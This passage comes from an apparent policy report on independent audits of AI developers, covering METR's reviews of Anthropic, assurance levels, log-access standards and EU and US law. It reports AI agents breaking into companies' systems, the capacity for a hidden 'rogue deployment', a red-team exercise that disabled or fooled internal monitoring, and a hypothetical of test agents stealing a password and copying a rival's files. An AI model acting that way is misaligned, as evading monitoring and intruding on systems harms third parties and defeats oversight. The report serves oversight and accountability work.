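The weights also can't show that the importer raised the agent's payment limit in March, or that nobody has read its alerts since. The auditor needs internal records for that, and staff who can explain them. Interviews can reveal a false statement that the documents repeat, but one or two may not be enough. If 10% of employees know that a company's answer is wrong, interviewing one randomly chosen employee has a 10% chance of revealing this, and interviewing 15 has a 79% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁵), assuming that employees who know will say so.

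Records are more useful than model weights for working out what an agent has already done. An investigator with the weights of the model behind the Hugging Face attack, but no transcripts, would have had no reason to suspect that the message board existed.

### How far the auditor has to trust the company

Brundage and colleagues classify audits by how much confidence they justify, using four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

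| Level | What the auditor takes on trust | Evidence needed | Conclusion it permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Much of what the company says | Tests of a particular system, with some non-public information | How that system behaves, if the company was honest |
| AAL-2 | Less of what the company says | More non-public information, covering the company as a whole | How well the company manages its risks, with less reliance on its word |
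| AAL-3 | Few assumptions | The full range of relevant systems and internal processes | Similar conclusions with more confidence, though serious deception remains possible |
| AAL-4 | Nothing that could hide serious deception | Enough independent evidence to expose such deception | The company did not deceive the auditor in any way that matters |

They recommend that all developers of advanced models start with AAL-1, which they considered the best current practice in January 2026. AAL-2 is their near-term goal for the leading companies. They judge that AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible, and want companies to begin with pilot projects.

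The levels are useful because "independently audited" could describe any of them. For example, a developer might claim that its staff review every payment alert within a day. At AAL-1, the auditor might read the written procedure and ask a manager whether staff follow it. At AAL-2, the auditor would compare a sample of alerts with the review records. To reach AAL-4, the auditor would also need to establish that the developer had not removed alerts from the system or written the review records just before the audit.

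### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic argues in published reports that its models are unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe, and METR has reviewed several of these reports. In these reviews, Anthropic chooses the claims and most of the evidence, and METR looks for weaknesses.

For the 2025 review, Anthropic shared its unredacted report, an internal critique of it and some test data. METR followed up on five topics in writing and in calls. To check for misrepresentation, METR also got permission to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers to its checklist of assumptions. Anthropic asked for volunteers, and METR could contact them and other staff privately. It completed only one interview before publishing, which revealed no substantial inconsistency. METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into the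 newer model.

When it released the review, METR acknowledged that it had taken many of Anthropic's answers on good faith and that its methods would not work against a developer trying to game the process. The corrected answer about training pressure shows that questions can uncover an honest mistake, but a company that meant to mislead METR could have repeated its first answer.

For the Opus 4.6 review in early 2026, METR asked more than two dozen questions. Anthropic told METR privately that an automated scan for training tasks that might reward power-seeking had failed on 4% of the tasks. Staff had checked those by hand, which largely reassured METR. Anthropic also disclosed methodological problems in a sabotage test, so the model was probably worse at sabotage than the published score suggested. METR became slightly less worried about that score but slightly more worried that other experiments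 had undetected problems.

Another exchange led METR to discover an inaccurate claim in Anthropic's public report. Anthropic had surveyed 16 employees about whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. According to the report, none of them thought the model met the company's threshold. Five had initially answered differently, and Anthropic had followed up with them. METR explains in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that one of the five had never directly given the answer Anthropic's summary implied. METR expected Anthropic to correct the report.

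The survey form was also a problem because the lowest estimate employees could choose was "<50%", so all 16 could have chosen it while believing there was a 40% chance. METR judged that the report's evidence didn't establish its conclusion, but agreed with the conclusion because of METR's own tests and because the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without credible reports of it automating a dangerous field of research. METR would have had no such public record for a model that Anthropic used only internally.

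Anthropic could have vetoed publication of either 2026 review but didn't. METR had permission to tell the public that it was working on them, so people would have noticed if one had never appeared. In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed a later report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of that report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic still had a veto over publication, and it redacted nothing.

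### The Frontier Risk Report

A review of one company's argument can miss whatever the company left out. In May 2026 METR published an assessment it had built itself, covering Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR tested the companies' most capable internal models. According to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, it could read the models' chains of thought. The companies also gave METR non-public information, including how they used agents internally. Each company received a private report, according to Neal & Leroy (2026), METR's law firm.

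METR assessed whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small one in early 2026, but that they couldn't hide a large one from an active investigation. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that the breadth of access let METR put an upper bound on the risk without the caveats it had needed in earlier projects.

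One METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving agent. The researcher disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort, but would have been caught almost immediately if the software had also monitored the researcher's notes. This is good evidence that monitoring an agent's reasoning helps, and METR could not have got it from documents. A similar exercise at OpenAI later found weaknesses too. Other parts of the assessment still relied on the companies' word, including their statements that they had not intentionally trained models to make their reasoning look readable.

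Each company could decide which of its non-public evidence METR disclosed, but had no editorial control over the public report.

### More access and more redactions

METR's most extensive work at Anthropic ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR devoted the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to it. METR held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate would not have surprised them.

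Anthropic could redact any non-public information. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose these removals, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The omissions include estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. In the Opus 4.6 report, by contrast, Anthropic had redacted five passages, which had little influence on METR's conclusions.

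The redactions do more damage here because much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. If a redacted log simply showed that an agent had paid the wrong account, a trustworthy auditor could report that in a sentence. But when experts disagree about what the evidence means, readers need to see it to judge which interpretation is better.

Anthropic also withdrew a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and improving its models' capabilities. METR was partway through the check and had not yet reached a conclusion. The public knows about the withdrawal because METR was able to report it.

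METR's access revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private statements. The company's public report in August said that AI had sped up research significantly, but by a factor of less than two. According to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version was less certain. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, which it considered more likely too high than too low, but it said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement may have been accurate, but "roughly two" would have been more informative.

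Anthropic uses a threshold as a warning that AI is speeding up its research too much. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but says it is plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

| METR's work | Who set the scope | Who chose the data | What the company could remove |
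|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report | Anthropic, through the claims in its report | Anthropic, plus answers to METR's questions | Confidential information; it removed nothing from the review |
| Three reviews, March to October 2026 | Anthropic, in the same way | Anthropic; METR asked further questions for the first two | Anything, including the whole review; METR reworded one minor point |
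| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | METR, in agreements with four companies | METR for its tests; the companies for internal information | Their own non-public evidence |
| Research-speed assessment, November 2026 | METR and Anthropic, until Anthropic withdrew one check | Anthropic supplied internal data; METR also interviewed staff | Any non-public information; it removed most of the key evidence |

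Anthropic could have blocked the March review. For the November assessment, it had the right to make redactions, but METR described no veto. The lack of a reported veto was an improvement, yet readers got less of the important evidence in November than in March. An access standard therefore has to limit redactions as well as vetoes.

### The agreement on Claude's break-ins

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that METR would independently investigate the incidents in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems. The agreement gives METR transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, so it can look for a wider pattern. METR could not do this in its investigation at OpenAI. Anthropic's employees may also share confidential information with METR, which should make interviews more useful. The agreement initially lasts eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it.

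Those eight weeks would have ended by late November if the work began in September. METR does not appear to have published any results by 23 November. *Updates*, its list of publications, had no report on the incidents, though the list is incomplete (it also lacks METR's report on the Hugging Face attack). The terms look better than OpenAI's, but how much they helped will depend on whether METR could choose its own transcripts and what Anthropic redacts.

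### What an access standard would contain

After the Hugging Face attack, METR said that investigators of such incidents should be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts or use the original test environments, and interview staff, according to The Decoder. METR estimated that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggested narrower initial investigations to establish the basic facts sooner.

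The auditor should choose which transcripts to review. The company must first report how many transcripts exist for the period and deposit a Merkle root covering all of them. The auditor then draws numbers at random, perhaps 100 out of 50,000, and the company must produce those transcripts with their inclusion proofs. The proofs prevent the company from swapping an embarrassing transcript for a harmless one. But it could have left some out before calculating the root, so the auditor should also compare the total with an independent record, such as a cloud host's bills.

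Auditors should be able to search the logs themselves, through a read-only account on a copy of the log store. If the company's engineers run the searches, they may misunderstand what the auditor wants, and they will learn what the auditor suspects. The system should record every search, in case the company later complains that the auditor looked at something outside the agreement. An outside custodian could keep that record until the audit ends, so the company can't track the auditor's searches the way Meta reportedly tracked those of Japanese regulators.

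The company must also confirm which model the auditor is testing, and whether customers and its own staff use the same one. Where the hardware allows it, a signed hash of the weights can support the company's statement. If the company changes the model during the audit, the auditor needs to know which results still apply. Brundage and colleagues want every audit finding to state the assumptions it depends on, and to lapse automatically when one of them stops being true.

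Time and computing power determine which questions an auditor can answer. Suppose an auditor suspects that a change to an agent's instructions raised its rate of unauthorised payments from 5% to 10%. The auditor would need about 430 runs with each set of instructions to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. At three million tokens a run, the test would use about 2.6 billion tokens. An auditor who could run each set only 20 times would probably find nothing, and the company could truthfully say that an independent test had found no significant effect.

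Auditors also need the right to report which requests the company refused. The published report should list each important request, whether the company met it in full, in part or not at all, and the reason it gave. The list should also include answers that came too late to use. METR's table of missing evidence and its disclosure of the cancelled check are good models. Without this list, readers can't tell whether an auditor looked for evidence of a problem and found none, or never got to look.

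The auditor should decide when to publish and what to conclude, but the company needs a chance to correct factual errors and request redactions, perhaps within 14 days. It should mark each redaction and give one of a few permitted reasons, such as an unrepaired security hole. Somebody has to check these reasons. In the Opus 4.6 review, METR found a small error: Anthropic had labelled one passage as intellectual property when it was only commercially sensitive. An independent referee with access to the full text could settle disputes.

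### Trade secrets and security

The strongest objection to broad access is that an auditor might leak something valuable or dangerous. Anthropic said its November redactions removed information that could accelerate other AI developers. A competitor who learned how Anthropic had improved its training methods could copy them within weeks, and no court could take that knowledge back. Stolen model weights could also reach people who would use them for attacks.

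A standard that required developers to send weights and full transcripts to every accredited auditor would give thieves many more places to steal them from. Attackers have already targeted auditors. METR disclosed in August 2026 that thieves had stolen one of its keys for using public models and that attackers had later probed its systems, though it believes they reached no sensitive information.

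Most audits don't need such copies. The auditor can work on the developer's premises, in a secure room whose computers can't send data out. For experiments on the weights, the auditor writes code that runs on the developer's servers, and only the results leave the room. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. They point out that companies already share secrets under controlled terms with financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers.

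METR (2026) has adopted similar precautions in its own offices, where it sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only researchers working directly on an unreleased model know about it, and they refer to it by a codename.

METR and Redwood could not consult OpenAI's evidence while they were writing, so auditors who work on site in a secure room should keep access to it until publication. The developer can also watch what auditors do in the room, so they need somewhere private to discuss suspicions and keep notes.

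Graded disclosure determines how much of the evidence each audience sees afterwards. In the invoice example, the auditor might see the full transcript, a regulator might receive the full audit report, and the public might read that the agent had overlooked a conflict between two account numbers. For technical secrets, a range can often replace an exact figure. Anthropic could have let METR publish, to use invented percentages, that a measure of algorithmic progress had "risen by between 50% and 150%", without revealing how. Brundage and colleagues also suggest using AI to summarise material that is too sensitive to share. That would work only if the auditor could check the summaries against some of the originals, since AI readers made serious mistakes in the Hugging Face investigation.

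These arrangements address the security objection better than the commercial one, because some findings are themselves trade secrets. For example, an honest and detailed account of how fast a company's research is accelerating will help its rivals to some extent. In such cases, the full evidence could go to a regulator or a second auditor, who could then tell the public whether it supports the first auditor's conclusion. The public would still have to trust somebody, but not only an organisation that the company had invited in.

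### Independence and goodwill

METR doesn't charge the companies it assesses. It is funded by donations and raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. But companies give it free access and tokens, and it needs their permission to do its most important work. METR has said in the past that it did not intend to claim to have audited anything. It is fair not to call this work auditing, because the companies can largely set its terms.

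Personal ties can also matter. During the November assessment, one member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this, and a colleague without the conflict reviewed that person's work. Such conflicts will happen again, because few people have the skills to audit an AI developer and the developers want to hire them. Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies in either direction. These also protect trade secrets, because an auditor who joins a competitor may still remember them. But a long wait could drive good people away from auditing, particularly if AI companies pay much more.

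Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to disclose their financial relationships, and companies to accept standard terms so that they can't shop around for a lenient auditor. They favour an accreditation scheme and a body to supervise auditors, modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of American public companies. They want urgent work on alternatives to companies paying for their own audits. One possibility is that every developer pays into a fund and the supervising body assigns the auditors.

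METR's published conclusions give little sign that it has been lenient with Anthropic. It has called the company's evidence inadequate, found an inaccurate claim in a report and suggested that Anthropic's models may have crossed a warning threshold. Anthropic also deserves some credit, since it could have vetoed the first two criticisms. But published criticism can't show what an auditor decided not to ask for, or which companies never gave an auditor access. According to Bot Mutiny, METR itself notes that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

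## What current and proposed laws require

METR could examine OpenAI and Anthropic only because both companies agreed. Some AI laws now give outsiders a right to information, but most of that information is in documents that companies write about themselves, such as safety frameworks, risk summaries and incident reports. Of the laws compared below, only the EU's AI Act requires automatic logs, and only for high-risk systems.

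| | EU: high-risk systems | EU: most capable general-purpose models | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Providers and deployers | Providers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties need revenue above $500 million | As California | As California |
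| What they must log or document | Automatic log of events relevant to risk and monitoring | No event log; documents on the model, its evaluations and serious incidents | No event log; framework, release reports, risk summaries, incident reports | As California, with a more detailed framework | As California, plus a yearly audit report |
| How long they must keep it | Logs: at least six months | Under the Code of Practice, incident documentation: at least five years | Text redacted from published documents: five years | As California | Unredacted audit report: deployment plus five years |
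| Who may see it | Authorities, on a reasoned request | European Commission; outside evaluators under the Code | State emergency office; public sees redacted documents | State financial regulator; public sees redacted documents | Auditor, state emergency agency, attorney general; public sees redacted documents |
| Evidence after an incident | Provider may not alter the system while investigating until it has told the authorities | No express duty to suspend deletion | No specific duty | No specific duty | No specific duty |
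| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | The same | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations | Similar to California; also $1,000 a day for operating without a current disclosure statement |
| Start date | 2 December 2027 (stand-alone systems); 2 August 2028 (AI in regulated products) | Duties: 2 August 2025; enforcement: 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits 1 January 2028 |

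"Operations" are the arithmetic steps a computer performs to train a model. In all three states, the ordinary American duty to preserve evidence still applies once a company can expect a lawsuit.

### Logs under the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The log must serve four purposes, ranging from analysing risks to monitoring the system in use. The draft European standard groups events by these purposes.

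Article 19 requires the provider to keep these logs, and Article 26(6) requires the same of the deployer. Each has to keep only the logs under its own control. The retention period must be "appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system and at least six months, unless another law, most likely data-protection law, provides otherwise.

Suppose a software firm sells a recruitment tool that runs on an employer's servers and sends questions to another company's language model. The employer controls the tool's log and must keep it, while the software firm may control no logs. The model's developer holds the raw chain of thought, but it is neither the provider nor the deployer of the recruitment tool, so neither article requires it to keep anything.

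An applicant whom the tool rejected in March might complain in November, two months after the six-month minimum for keeping logs ended. The authorities could argue that six months was too short for a recruitment system because patterns of discrimination emerge slowly. The employer could reply that it had kept applicants' personal data for no longer than necessary. Article 86 gives the applicant a right to an explanation of the tool's role in the decision, but not to the log.

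These rules do not apply yet. The EU postponed them in July 2026 through an amending law, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which set the two dates in the table. Its opening recitals attribute the delay to late technical standards and national enforcement arrangements, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. The amendment also narrowed one of the ways an AI system can be classed as high-risk. A system that only makes a service more efficient, automated or convenient no longer counts as a "safety component" of a product.

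### What a provider may not do after a serious incident

Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended Act, gives the definition. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
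- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The provider normally has up to 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it, but only 10 if it involved a death and 2 if it disrupted critical infrastructure.

The provider must then investigate. During the investigation, it may not alter the AI system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes until it has told the authorities what it plans to do. This is the closest any of these laws comes to a preservation duty, but the provider need not wait for the authorities' permission. The restriction applies only to changes made during an investigation, so engineers who wipe a machine to stop an attack could argue that they were repairing it rather than investigating. It also covers only the system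 and does not mention the logs.

Article 73 does not expressly require providers to suspend log deletion after an incident. If a batch of logs were due for deletion the next day, deleting it would be hard to reconcile with the provider's duty to cooperate with the authorities, but a clear rule would be easier to follow under pressure.

### The Commission's powers over general-purpose models

General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots and coding agents, come under separate rules. Article 91 lets the European Commission demand the documentation that a model's provider must keep, and any further information the Commission needs to check compliance. The request must state its purpose, the deadline and the fines for a wrong or misleading answer. The Commission can hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before sending the request.

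If the answers are not enough, Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also start an evaluation to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from its scientific panel. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, through an API or other technical means. A company that refuses faces the fine in the table.

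The Commission has much stronger rights than METR had. It doesn't need an invitation, and the company cannot veto its conclusions. But Article 91 does not require companies to keep logs, so the Commission could still find few records of what an agent did months earlier.

The Commission gained its power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026, twenty days after Hugging Face shut out OpenAI's agents.

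### The Code of Practice

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice explains how providers of general-purpose models can meet their duties. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI have signed its safety and security chapter. Meta has not, so it has to demonstrate compliance in some other way.

Signatories agree to give their evaluators adequate access, information, time and computing power. Adequate access may include a model's internal calculations, its chain of thought and a version with few safeguards, as far as security allows. The recommended time is at least 20 business days before release. A signatory should normally bring in independent outside evaluators for each new model and at least every six months for its most capable models. It can skip them for a model that qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed.

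This covers much of what auditors want for testing a model, though words such as "adequate" and "may include" leave the company room to refuse. It is much less useful to an investigator who wants records of how the company's own agents behaved.

The Code's deadlines for reporting incidents depend on the harm:

| Harm | First report |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
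| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The company must send updates at least every four weeks while the incident remains unresolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The reports must describe the chain of events, analyse the root cause and set out corrective measures. Signatories must keep the incident documentation for at least five years.

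The five-year retention period may not cover the transcripts behind a company's account of an incident. A company could write a careful 20-page account, keep it until 2031 and let the transcripts expire after 30 days. An authority might object that the transcripts were part of the relevant documentation, but the Code doesn't list them as something to keep. Without them, nobody outside the company could check whether the account was right.

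### California and New York

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. A catastrophic risk is roughly one that could kill or injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage, for example through a biological weapon or a model that escapes its developer's control. These developers must also publish a report with each new model and, every three months, send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any catastrophic risk from their internal use of models.

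That last duty is valuable because it covers models the public never sees. But the company writes the summary, and auditors have no right under the law to see the records behind it. The release report must say how much outside evaluators were involved, but a developer could comply by saying that none were.

A developer can redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns permit, and keep the removed text for five years, which lets an authority later compare the public version with the original. This retention requirement does not cover transcripts and logs that were never part of a published document.

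SB 53 also protects some whistleblowers. California employees responsible for assessing or managing risk can tell the state's attorney general about a specific and substantial danger to the public, and the developer may not retaliate. Such an employee could reveal that a summary had left something out, or that the company had shortened a retention period just after an incident.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to record their tests and results in enough detail for a third party to repeat the tests, and to keep those records for as long as the model was deployed, plus five years. The amended act largely follows California's SB 53, and the duty to keep such detailed records appears not to have survived. California's governor vetoed a bill with a similar duty in 2024.

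New York kept a shorter deadline for reporting incidents than California, 72 hours instead of 15 days. Both states require a report within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

The American fines are small for a large developer. If a developer has $20 billion in annual revenue, California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is 0.005% of that revenue. The EU's maximum of 3% of revenue would be $600 million.

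### The Illinois audit

Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers. From 1 January 2028, every large developer must hire an outside auditor each year. The auditor must understand frontier-model safety and have no financial interest in the developer, and the auditor's fee must not depend on the findings.

The developer cannot skip a year's audit, and it must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work. It can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises, restrict copying and impose a confidentiality agreement. METR and other auditors already accept similar precautions.

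The audit report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. Either office may ask to see the full report. A developer that deployed a model from 2028 to 2030 would have to keep the full report until 2035. The law sets no retention period for the evidence the auditor examined.

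The audit checks whether the developer followed its own framework, not whether the model is safe. Suppose the framework requires staff to test whether an agent can evade monitoring before anyone uses it internally. The auditor can check that staff ran the test, recorded the result and followed the framework's rules for approving the agent. The developer could still pass if the test was too easy or if the framework let a manager accept a bad result.

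The law firm Cooley describes these audits as more demanding, requiring complex judgements about model safety and evidence that safeguards work. An ambitious auditor might take that approach, and the duty to assess internal controls partly supports it. But the auditor's task under the statute is to determine whether the developer has complied with its requirements, and a developer could reasonably object to a verdict on anything else.

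In Brundage and colleagues' terms, the result could be anywhere from AAL-1 to AAL-2, depending on how the auditor reads "reasonably necessary". An auditor could argue for original records with their timestamps, and the developer might offer a summary spreadsheet instead. The law does not specify which is enough, and if the timestamps don't exist, the auditor can't get them even with a right to necessary materials.

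Cooley also warns that audit reports could guide regulators and be used as evidence in lawsuits, and advises developers to review the role of legal privilege. Privilege protects some communications between a company and its lawyers from disclosure, so a developer that routed its most candid reviews through lawyers could leave the auditor with only the less candid ones.

Illinois, like New York, requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours. The 72 hours start when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened. A company that misreads the signs, as OpenAI's leaders did when the package server crashed on 4 July, could therefore go weeks without having to report the incident.

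### Bills in Congress

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three proposals that would create a federal regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. The proposals differ most in who would examine a model and when.

The FRONTIER Act would require each very large developer to retain an independent verification organisation licensed by the government, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary of the July version by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. The organisation would have access to unredacted material and would assess whether the developer's safeguards reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. The Illinois audit doesn't assess results in this way. The maximum fine would be $1 million per violation per day, so the maximum for a single violation would reach the EU's $600 million in the earlier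 example after 600 days.

That July version would also have overridden the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, including Illinois's audit requirement. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that it went to House committees on 23 July. Trahan's revised bill leaves stronger state laws in place and sets no binding federal safety standards.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act also uses independent verification organisations, but makes government approval a condition of releasing an advanced model. That would give the regulator strong leverage to demand evidence before a release. A developer that kept a model for its own use would not need this approval.

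The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI developers. Hashim and colleagues explain that these evaluators would test models before both internal and external deployment. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Most of the measures would take effect 18 months after passage, so even if Congress passed the bill in January 2027, they would begin around July 2028.

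All three would therefore improve access for evaluators, but minimum records get far less attention. Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) lists safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and emergency powers in the SAFE AI Act, but no minimum log or retention period. The comparison by Hashim and colleagues mentions neither requirement for any of the three bills. An evaluator working inside the company could ask for better logs during a test, but one who visits six months later cannot.

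Anthropic has circulated a weaker alternative. Its leaked draft also required outside evaluators but let them certify themselves, without a licence or official standards, according to *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026). A critic quoted in the article expected evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The Commerce Department would have needed a court order to block a model. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the draft's language on overriding state laws.

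None of these proposals is likely to become law soon in its present form. A new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

### New state bills and a White House accord

California may move faster. On 7 December 2026 its lawmakers introduced a package that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, safety standards and emergency shutdown plans, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that the session's new bills also cover independent oversight of frontier developers. This oversight could fill the largest gap in SB 53 if it included a right to see internal records.

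A federal law could still override state rules. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a June 2026 discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, that combined independent verification with a three-year block on state rules. Newsweek notes that this draft could conflict with some of California's new proposals.

The earliest outside audits may come from a voluntary agreement. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed with the White House to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). That deadline is a year before the Illinois requirement begins. But the agreement is not a statute, so it gives the auditors no legal right to transcripts.

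### The new Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A company that can't or won't produce evidence may find it harder to defend itself in court, although the directive contains no general duty to keep logs.

Suppose a consumer asks an AI agent to tidy a laptop, and the agent corrupts ten years of family photographs. The owner pays €900 to have them restored and sues the agent's manufacturer. Under Article 9, the owner must present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The court can then order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence it holds, such as the agent's log of the incident. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and must protect trade secrets. It can also require the manufacturer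 to present the evidence in a form that people can easily understand, which would help if the transcript were a million words long.

If the manufacturer refuses, Article 10 requires the court to presume that the product was defective, though the manufacturer can try to rebut this. The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if the owner shows that they are likely and technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove.

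A manufacturer that deleted the log under a 30-day policy would be in a stronger position than one that refused to hand it over, because the disclosure duty covers only evidence the manufacturer has. However, the court must presume a defect if the product didn't meet a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred, and the directive's recitals apply this to products that lack a logging function required by law. Once Article 12 takes effect, this presumption could help someone injured by a high-risk system with no log. It wouldn't help the owner of the photographs, because a file-tidying agent is not high-risk.

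The directive also leaves out many losses that agents cause. It compensates people, not companies, for injury, damage to property and the loss of data they don't use for work. The furniture importer could not use it to recover the £4,800, and Hugging Face could not have used it against OpenAI. (In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have let courts order companies to preserve evidence about high-risk systems. It withdrew the proposal in 2025.)

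### An internal test of an unreleased model

Suppose a California developer with $20 billion in revenue trains a model above the 10²⁶ threshold and doesn't plan to release it. In January 2027 its staff test copies of the model as payment agents with a simulated bank. Some of the agents get onto the internet, steal a password and copy files from a rival company. Nobody is hurt. The developer deletes its test transcripts after 30 days, and in July the rival traces the intrusion to the developer's network.

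The EU's logging rules would not apply, even after December 2027. A payment agent is probably not high-risk, and the Act excludes research, testing and development before a system reaches the market or enters service. That exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", as Osborne Clarke's text shows. The agents did reach the real world, but their developer had intended a simulation, so it is doubtful that this counts as such testing. The exclusion would end if the developer's staff in Dublin began paying real invoices with the agent, because "putting into service" includes a company's own use of a system in the EU. Even then, the logging rules would apply only if the system were high-risk.

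It is less clear whether the EU's rules on general-purpose models apply. They cover models on the EU market, and this one is not for sale. But a recital to the Act states that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations, even where other models used only internally would be exempt. If the developer had signed the Code and accepted that it covered this model, it would have to send the Commission an incident report within five days of learning of a serious breach. By July it would have to analyse the root cause without the transcripts.

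California's law covers the model because it applies once training has begun. The developer's quarterly summaries would have to address catastrophic risk from internal use. But the break-in might not count as a "critical safety incident", since nobody was killed or injured and the damage was far below $1 billion. It would then count only if the model had deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that showed materially increased catastrophic risk. The developer would have to decide whether its agents had done that, using whatever records it still had. New York and Illinois would set a shorter deadline, but the developer would have to make a similar judgement.

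The ordinary duty to preserve evidence would arise by July at the latest, when the rival made contact and a lawsuit became likely. By then, the transcripts would have been gone for about five months.

None of the laws in the table clearly requires the developer to have made or kept:

- a log of each tool call in the test, with its arguments, result and exact time
- the agents' chain of thought and their messages to one another
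- a second record from a gateway that the agents could not alter
- copies of the affected machines from before the repair
- the model checkpoint, prompts, test environment and grading code
- the alerts that the test set off, and the name of whoever decided to let it continue
- a count of all the runs, against which an auditor could check the transcripts

In 2028, the developer's first Illinois auditor could request any of these that were reasonably necessary to check whether the developer had followed its framework. If the framework did not cover retention, the developer could reply that it had deleted the transcripts on schedule, and the auditor could still find the developer in substantial compliance.

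## Arguments for and against a legal duty of auditability

The developer of the unreleased payment agent could delete its test transcripts on schedule without clearly breaking any law. The argument that the law should prevent this has four premises:

1. An AI agent's misbehaviour can harm people outside the company that built it.
2. That company holds most of the evidence of what the agent did.
3. The company can narrow or withdraw any access it grants voluntarily.
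4. Nobody can later order the company to produce evidence that it never made or has already deleted.

If all four are true, outsiders will sometimes be unable to find out what harmed them. A law could prevent this by requiring developers to create certain records, keep them and show them to a qualified outsider. But supporters also have to show that such a law would secure the evidence at a reasonable cost, and most of the disagreement is about that.

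### How well the premises hold up

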